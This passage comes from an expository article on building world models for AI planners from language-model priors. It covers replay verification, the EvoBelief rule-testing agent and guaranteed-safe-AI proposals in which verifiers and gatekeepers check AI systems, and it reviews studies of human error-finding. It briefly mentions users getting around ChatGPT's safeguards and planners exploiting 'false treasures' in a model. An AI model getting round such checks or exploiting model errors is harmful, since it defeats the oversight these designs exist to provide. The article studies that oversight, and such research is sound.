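*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a method that combines this check with the mixture. It starts with the informative prior alone and adds the smallest share of the vague prior that removes the conflict. With 16 journeys and a threshold of 5%, that share would be about 8%. The method leaves a good prior unchanged, but it uses the same data to choose the mixture and then to update it, so the final uncertainty may be too small.

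A builder can also use the Bayes factor to choose between the two priors outright. After 16 journeys it favours the vague prior by about 145 to 1. The same calculation works for two causal graphs, or for two programs that assign probabilities to outcomes. However, it only compares the candidates the builder supplies. If both leave out deliveries, it will favour the one that fits better without indicating that something is missing.

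### What replay verification misses

If a program predicts a single outcome, it has no probability distribution that can be widened to allow for a wrong prior. The usual safeguard is replay verification, which improved scores in all of Rodionov's first four comparisons on ARC-AGI-3. It catches every contradiction between the program and the recorded observations, but it can't test the program in situations that haven't been recorded.

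Zhu and Simmons (2024) ran into this limit with a simulated kitchen robot in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*. A language model wrote rules for what the robot should do, and the system replayed each rule on the situation that had prompted it. One possible rule tells the robot to pick up an object it has to move whenever the object is in view and the gripper is empty. That rule passes the replay, but after the robot puts the object in the right place, it picks the object up again. Zhu and Simmons therefore had the system detect such loops and ask for a different action. The system also favoured rules that had led quickly to finished tasks. This reduced the influence of bad rules but did not prove that any rule was correct.

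The chance of missing an error is easy to calculate if the record consists of independent attempts. If an error shows up in a share r of attempts, the chance that N attempts all miss it is

(1 − r)^N

A program that passes N new attempts may still contain errors, but we can be 95% confident that they affect at most about 3/N of such attempts, or 7.5% when N is 40. The attempts have to be new because the language model may have fitted its program to the old ones. The limit also applies only to attempts of the same kind, so it may not hold for a planner, which rarely acts like the random player that produced the record.

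### A program that passes every test and loses

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* measures how much damage a wrong prior can do. It takes a chess variant played on a five-by-five board, one of the games that Lehrach and colleagues invented, and adds a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. Without the rule, such a game is a draw.

The rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. It came up far more often in games between planners, although the study's figures range from 28% to about half.

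GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs, each from a record of about 40 random games and a description that left out the new rule. Nine of the programs reproduced their records perfectly, and none of those nine records contained a game that the new rule had decided. The rule decides a random game with probability r = 0.0253, so the chance that it decides none of 40 games is 0.9747⁴⁰, or 36%. Reducing that chance to 5% would have taken 117 random games per program.

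A planner using each of the nine programs then played against the same planner using the true rules. Counting a draw as half a win, the planners with the incomplete programs won 34.5% of games, compared with 49.9% when both sides had the true rules. The nine programs might have contained other mistakes, so a second test used a handwritten program that lacked only this rule. The planner won 40.4% of games with this program and 49.5% with the true rules, over 2,400 games in each condition, so the missing rule alone lowered its win rate by about 9 percentage points.

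The handwritten program was right about more than 98% of the positions that the planner visited. But it treated every 100-move game as a draw, so the planner gained nothing from being ahead on pieces at the move limit. Average accuracy gives a rare position that decides the game the same weight as any other. Dainese and colleagues' program for Reacher, by contrast, predicted poorly but supported good decisions. Anyone building a world model for planning needs to measure the results of the plans as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

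Random records may still be adequate for some games. In Connect Four, none of the several extra rules tried was both rare in random play and important in skilled play. For noughts and crosses, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no errors that could affect the planner. The extra chess rule was chosen to expose the problem, so the study shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

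More examples didn't teach the language model the missing rule. GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.4 each wrote 20 programs, with 200 games to start and new ones for each revision, and all 40 programs still lacked the rule. The error reports turned out to have cut off the expected results, so the language model could hardly have learned from them. When the test was repeated with corrected reports, none of the 12 programs acquired the rule, though nine were right about nearly everything else. When the description included the rule, the language model encoded it on the first attempt.

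This seems to contradict WorldCoder, which learned from experience how its teleporters worked. One difference is that WorldCoder's description didn't contain a full set of rules, whereas the chess description appeared to be complete. In a small additional test, Claude Sonnet examined the mismatches and concluded that its program already matched the specification. A stated rule may therefore act like a very narrow prior, although a few tests with one game can't establish this.

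The study also includes a game with hidden information, called Beacon. Each player has a hidden type, which determines the safe move on every turn, and a wrong move loses immediately. After eight safe moves each, the players guess each other's types from the moves they have seen. The author wrote a program that infers the type correctly until the final round and then reverses it. Random players reach that round once in 65,536 games, so 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games found no errors. The planner lost all 1,200 games it played with this program. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent planners exposed the error.

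For a robot in an office, the equivalent is to test the program on the routes its planner prefers, since it will use those. The author could generate competent games from the true rules, but the robot doesn't have the true rules, so it has to carry out some plans and compare each step with the program's prediction.

### Choosing an informative experiment

A robot can find errors sooner if it chooses actions for which its candidate models make different predictions. Information theory gives a measure of how useful an action is likely to be:

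expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and each model is weighted by its current probability. In the corridor with the keys, two programs are equally probable, one in which keys break in the lock and one in which they don't. Walking to the next square provides 0 bits, because both programs predict the same result. Opening a door and checking whether the key broke provides 1 bit, which is enough to tell which program is right. If the robot's sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the check provides only 0.53 bits, so the robot may have to repeat it.

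Like a prior of zero, the measure gives no weight to possibilities that every candidate program rules out. If every program treats a 100-move chess game as a draw, playing to move 100 appears to provide no information. Some experiments therefore have to come from another source, such as a person, a surprising result or an untested assumption in the current plan. The system also has to act on what it finds, which some Pinductor runs failed to do when their rule for Block was wrong.

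### How EvoBelief tests its rules

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built an agent around this kind of testing. A language model whose weights never change suggests actions and predicts their results, so its general knowledge serves as the starting prior. The agent also keeps a separate set of rules about the environment, which is empty at first. Each rule has the form

condition C and action A ⇒ result Y

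When a prediction fails, or the agent lacks a fact it needs for its next decision, the system proposes one or more rules. The event that prompted a rule doesn't count as evidence for it. In the tests with many short episodes, a rule has to succeed in at least two episodes and with at least two different sets of objects before it can influence later predictions and plans. At least one of these successes must come from a decision that the rule didn't influence.

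The agent can collect this evidence during ordinary tasks or run an experiment. It runs an experiment only if it can carry out the steps, no accepted rule answers the question, and at least two plausible results would lead to different next actions. It decides in advance which results would support the rule and which would contradict it. Unclear results count as neither.

A counterexample first narrows the rule to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule loses its influence but can regain it later. Repeated counterexamples remove the rule altogether once no evidence supports it.

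Wang and colleagues tested how well this corrects a wrong prior in three versions of a MiniGrid task. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the room beyond. The red key matches the door's color but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent isn't told about the change. The first version has no other surprises. In the second, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the third, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent has to operate the door again with empty hands to open it.

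The table gives success rates before and after the change of key, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model. "Prior alone" is an agent that uses the language model's predictions and learns no rules. WorldEvolver is an earlier system that learns from stored experiences.

| Version | Prior alone | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of key only | 48%, then 50% | 20%, then 27% | 83%, then 78% |
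| Door shut and hands empty | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 62%, then 95% |
| Two steps to open the door | 2%, then 0% | 7%, then 17% | 78%, then 82% |

The researchers designed the last two versions so that the prior would fail and 24 steps would be too few for lucky discoveries. The near-zero scores for the prior alone are therefore unsurprising. In one episode from these versions, an ordinary language-model agent unlocked the door on its fifteenth step and spent the remaining steps trying to walk through it while it was still closed. WorldEvolver is a better comparison because it can learn, and EvoBelief did much better than WorldEvolver in all three versions.

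Wang and colleagues also tested the two harder versions on layouts they had not used during development. EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of episodes and the prior alone in 1.3%. After the team swapped the names of colours and rooms, the figures were 80.8% and 7.1%, so the rules didn't depend on familiar names.

In episode 5 of one run, the agent accepted the rule that the blue key opens the door, then dropped it within three decisions because the rule ignored whether the door was locked. A more precise rule replaced it in episode 6 and worked until the key changed, then failed in episodes 21 and 22. An experiment confirmed a new rule for the green key in episode 26. The two failures made the system set aside the evidence from before the change. If it had weighed all its evidence equally, twenty episodes of success with the blue key would have acted like a strong wrong prior.

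Without experiments, the agent's success rate on the development layouts fell from 79.2% to 0.4%, because it never gathered enough independent evidence to accept the important rules. Experiments also helped directly by making the agent try things. An agent that ran experiments but couldn't carry out plans based on accepted rules still succeeded in 57.1% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same layouts.

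Requiring independent confirmation made almost no difference. The agent completed 68.3% of episodes when it could use a rule after a single success. Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and note that the environment is deterministic. The requirement might matter more in environments where chance affects the outcome, because a single success is much weaker evidence there, but this test can't confirm that.

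The gains were smaller where the prior was mostly right. On ALFWorld, EvoBelief with Haiku 4.5 completed 66.4% of tasks, compared with 42.5% for the prior alone. When both could also look up earlier experiences, they completed 68.7% and 57.5%. Stored experiences evidently provide some of the same information as the rules.

The hardest test was Reactor Lab, where the agent has to work out a formula that links a crystal's properties to a reactor's frequency. General knowledge can't supply the formula's numbers. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 difficult ones, while none of the other agents completed any. EvoBelief proposed rival formulas, used experiments to narrow them down, and accepted one only after that formula correctly predicted the frequency for a new crystal.

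Noise remained a problem for EvoBelief, which found no acceptable formula in any of the five tasks, out of 24, where the relevant property was a radiation reading with a random background. Wang and colleagues suggest that environments with random outcomes need statistical tests instead of a fixed number of successes. They also note that real experiments can be expensive or irreversible and may need strict limits or human approval. For example, the office robot shouldn't set off the fire alarm just to learn whether it stops the lift.

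## Can people inspect and check a world model seeded this way?

Some assumptions are too dangerous or expensive to test by experiment, so people have to check them by reading the model. Several proposals for safer AI depend on the claim that people can read an explicit world model, test its parts separately and prove that a plan is safe according to it. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a large neural network.

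Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose checking an AI system with three components:

- a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's actions
- a safety specification, which states formally which effects are acceptable
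- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose the office robot operates the lift, and the specification is that the doors must never close on anyone. A simple model might have six floors, doors that are open or closed, a doorway that is clear or blocked, and an alarm that is on or off. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 states. A verifier can check the robot's plan in all of them, whereas a test covers only the states that come up during the test.

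A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so an AI system can search for the proof without anyone having to trust it. But no such program can check whether the world model matches the building.

### Who writes the world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
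| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | Causal models from a learned generator, which people test against models that experts have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that domain experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

They suggest having language models write world models as probabilistic programs, and cite work by Wong and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues as examples. Such a program could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect the main difficulty to be making it accurate.

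The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA (2025) originally wanted frontier AI and human experts to build a "gatekeeper", a system with a formal world model and safety specifications that would check other AI agents. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had later cancelled the machine-learning part because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

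One of the programme's aims is still for people and AI systems to write world models together. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's updated plan from May 2026, includes tools for this, and Ammann hopes to return to areas such as energy and transport as the tools improve. One first-round team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. But the programme ends in late 2027, and its current projects will provide more evidence about proving software correct than about modelling a hospital or a power grid.

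Yoshua Bengio and colleagues give language models a more temporary role. The "Scientist AI" they proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has a world model that generates causal theories and an inference machine that uses them to calculate the probability of an answer. They expect the world model to be much simpler than the inference machine, just as the rules of Go fit on a page of code but playing well takes a large neural network. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate the theories. Later, they would train a system from scratch so that it doesn't learn to imitate people.

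The 2026 version is harder to inspect than this suggests. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Most of its training text consists of claims with a source, such as "the manufacturer wrote that this lift holds eight people". A second component proposes statements that might explain the claims. People can read those statements, but the network assigns their probabilities and may also contain beliefs that are never expressed in words.

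*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by Bengio's non-profit LawZero, presents the safety case as a formal argument that depends on assumptions. The researchers have specified what labeling the training text must achieve, but haven't provided a finished algorithm for it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that an early prototype could use existing language models to label who said what and to pick out trusted facts. Those models' errors could then enter the predictor through the labels, even if it started from random weights.

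Thane Ruthenis's agenda gives language models the smallest role. In *Research Agenda* and the posts that follow it, he looks for an algorithm that would turn data into a standalone world model, organised as a hierarchy of concepts. A language model wouldn't supply the world model's contents. In an update on the funding site Manifund, he wrote that language models could speed up the mathematics of defining the algorithm once he has a formal description of the structure it should extract. He also wants mathematical certainty that the algorithm would only build a world model, because a process powerful enough to do that could be dangerous in itself. The agenda is still at the planning stage. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, from September 2025, he says he has done little work on assembling the data.

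### A valid proof about the wrong lift

Suppose a language model drafts this rule for the office lift:

```python
def close_doors(lift):
    if lift["doorway_blocked"]:
        lift["doors"] = "open"    # doors reopen when they touch something
    else:
        lift["doors"] = "closed"
```

Most lifts work this way, but this building has an old goods lift without a sensor. The verifier checks all 48 states and correctly proves that, in the model, the doors never close on anyone, but the real doors can still close on a visitor.

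Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to supply ε, and an error rate measured on random tests may greatly understate the errors a planner will encounter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a planner can find "false treasures", rewards that exist only in the model. In the Block task, Pinductor's planner similarly kept trying a shortcut that didn't exist.

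Their other reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. This is a good argument for explicit models. A lift engineer could spot the mistake in seconds from the comment in the code, which nobody could do from a neural network's weights. But the comment only helps if the engineer reads it and thinks to question it.

People are harder to model than lifts. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. If a visitor might stand still, step back or step into the doorway, the robot has to allow for all three. The guarantee then doesn't depend on predicting which of these the visitor will do, but the robot might never be able to close the doors in a busy lobby.

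The specification can be wrong too. Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, told 80,000 Hours that it is essentially impossible to define harm with a formula when people and society are involved. His predictor would instead take a description of harm in ordinary language and give a less certain answer if the description had several plausible meanings.

### Misleading names and long programs

A reviewer can read every line of a program and still misunderstand it. Suppose the robot may close the doors only when this function returns "true":

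```python
def doorway_clear(robot):
    return robot["metres_to_nearest_person"] > 1.0
```

The function `doorway_clear` checks only that nobody is within a metre of the robot, so it returns "true" even if a visitor is standing in the doorway two metres away. The verifier can prove that the robot closes the doors only when `doorway_clear` is true, but a reviewer who trusts the name will think this means the doorway is empty.

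Bengio and colleagues recognise a similar risk in their design, where a statement's meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence as well as its wording. For a program, one precaution is to replace a function's name with a neutral one, such as `f17`, and ask the reviewer to describe what the function does. Another is to run the function on a test case where a person is in the doorway.

Long programs also take a long time to review. WorldCoder's program for ALFWorld had just over 250 lines, which a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour could finish in about an hour and a quarter. Ammann mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. Reading that many lines at the same speed would take 80 hours, and the language model could produce a new version before the reviewer had finished. Dividing a program into small parts makes each part easier to read,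 but the reviewer also has to work out how the parts interact. In PoE-World, for example, each prediction depends on the weights of many small programs.

### How well do people find the errors?

No published study seems to have measured how many planted or natural errors people find in a world model that a language model drafted. The closest evidence comes from formal specifications, which are also precise and supposedly readable.

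In the most direct test, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, whether sets of formal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between "valid" and "invalid". They also tended to accept the rules, so they did worse on the invalid ones, and accepting invalid rules is the more dangerous mistake for someone reviewing a language model's draft.

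Professionals also find this work difficult. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) surveyed people at the engineering company Bosch, and 73% said that identifying inconsistent specifications was at least slightly hard. The survey didn't measure how many errors they missed.

Careful review can still find errors that a proof misses. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer compared 300 formal problems with their descriptions in words, without help from an AI model. The researchers confirmed errors in 22 problems, 21 of them through the review. Fourteen had errors in the specification itself. For nine of these, the researchers already had a proof that an executable version matched the specification, but both contained the same mistake. Nobody knows the total number of errors, so the study can't show how many the reviewer missed.

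A person reviewing a language model's drafts may have much more to correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), language models wrote formal specifications, each from a written requirement and a faulty program. Human analysts judged 15 of 50 specifications from GPT-5.5 to be correct, and 14 of 50 from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The checking software accepted more of the stronger models' specifications, but their specifications weren't correspondingly more faithful to the requirements. The faulty programs made the task harder than drafting from a good description.

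A direct study of world models would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a correct program for a building, plant errors such as the missing door sensor, and count how many of them lift engineers and programmers find. They would also need some programs without errors, to see how often reviewers object to a correct rule.

### Making review easier

Reviewers can compare the draft with a second one and start by checking the situations where their predictions differ. Language models often share errors, so the second draft should come from a source other than a language model, such as the lift's manual or its maintenance engineer. Here, the drafts would differ on what happens when something blocks the doorway.

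Recording where each assumption came from also helps reviewers decide what to check first. Ammann wants tools that let people inspect the origin of each choice, and Bengio and colleagues store claims with their sources. A record for the lift might look like this:

| Assumption | Origin | Check so far |
|---|---|---|
| Doors reopen when they touch something | Language model's draft | None |
| The lift holds eight people | Manufacturer's plate | An engineer read the plate |
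| Lunchtime adds 2 minutes | 28 recorded journeys | The estimate fits new journeys |

The first assumption needs attention, but it can't be traced further back than the language model, because the weights don't record which texts the rule came from. If the model names a source when asked, someone still has to confirm that the source exists and applies to this lift.

Domain experts can contribute more if they don't have to read code. *Validation Obligations* (2021) describes a formal model of European train-control rules, and building that model uncovered about 40 problems in the original requirements. For a second model, which covered a car's lights and speed control, the team made an interactive animation that people without formal training could examine. A lift engineer who watched the doors reopen in such an animation would probably notice the mistake.

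Automated checks can reduce how much people have to read, but they also make mistakes. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) tested specifications with short questions about what a program does. In one system, failed questions were more likely to point to requirements that professional analysts had independently marked as doubtful. In another, an expert checked 30 edits to the specification and found that five introduced new errors. Reviewers therefore need to check the corrections as well as the first draft.

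New data can reveal errors that every reader missed. Builders can use it for statistical checks and replay verification before the robot relies on the model. Ammann proposes tools that check whether incoming observations are consistent with the model while the system runs. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues would add a backup system that takes over when the model's assumptions no longer hold. With the lift, though, the first observation that contradicts the model could be an injury, so someone should test the doors with a cardboard box before the robot uses them around people.
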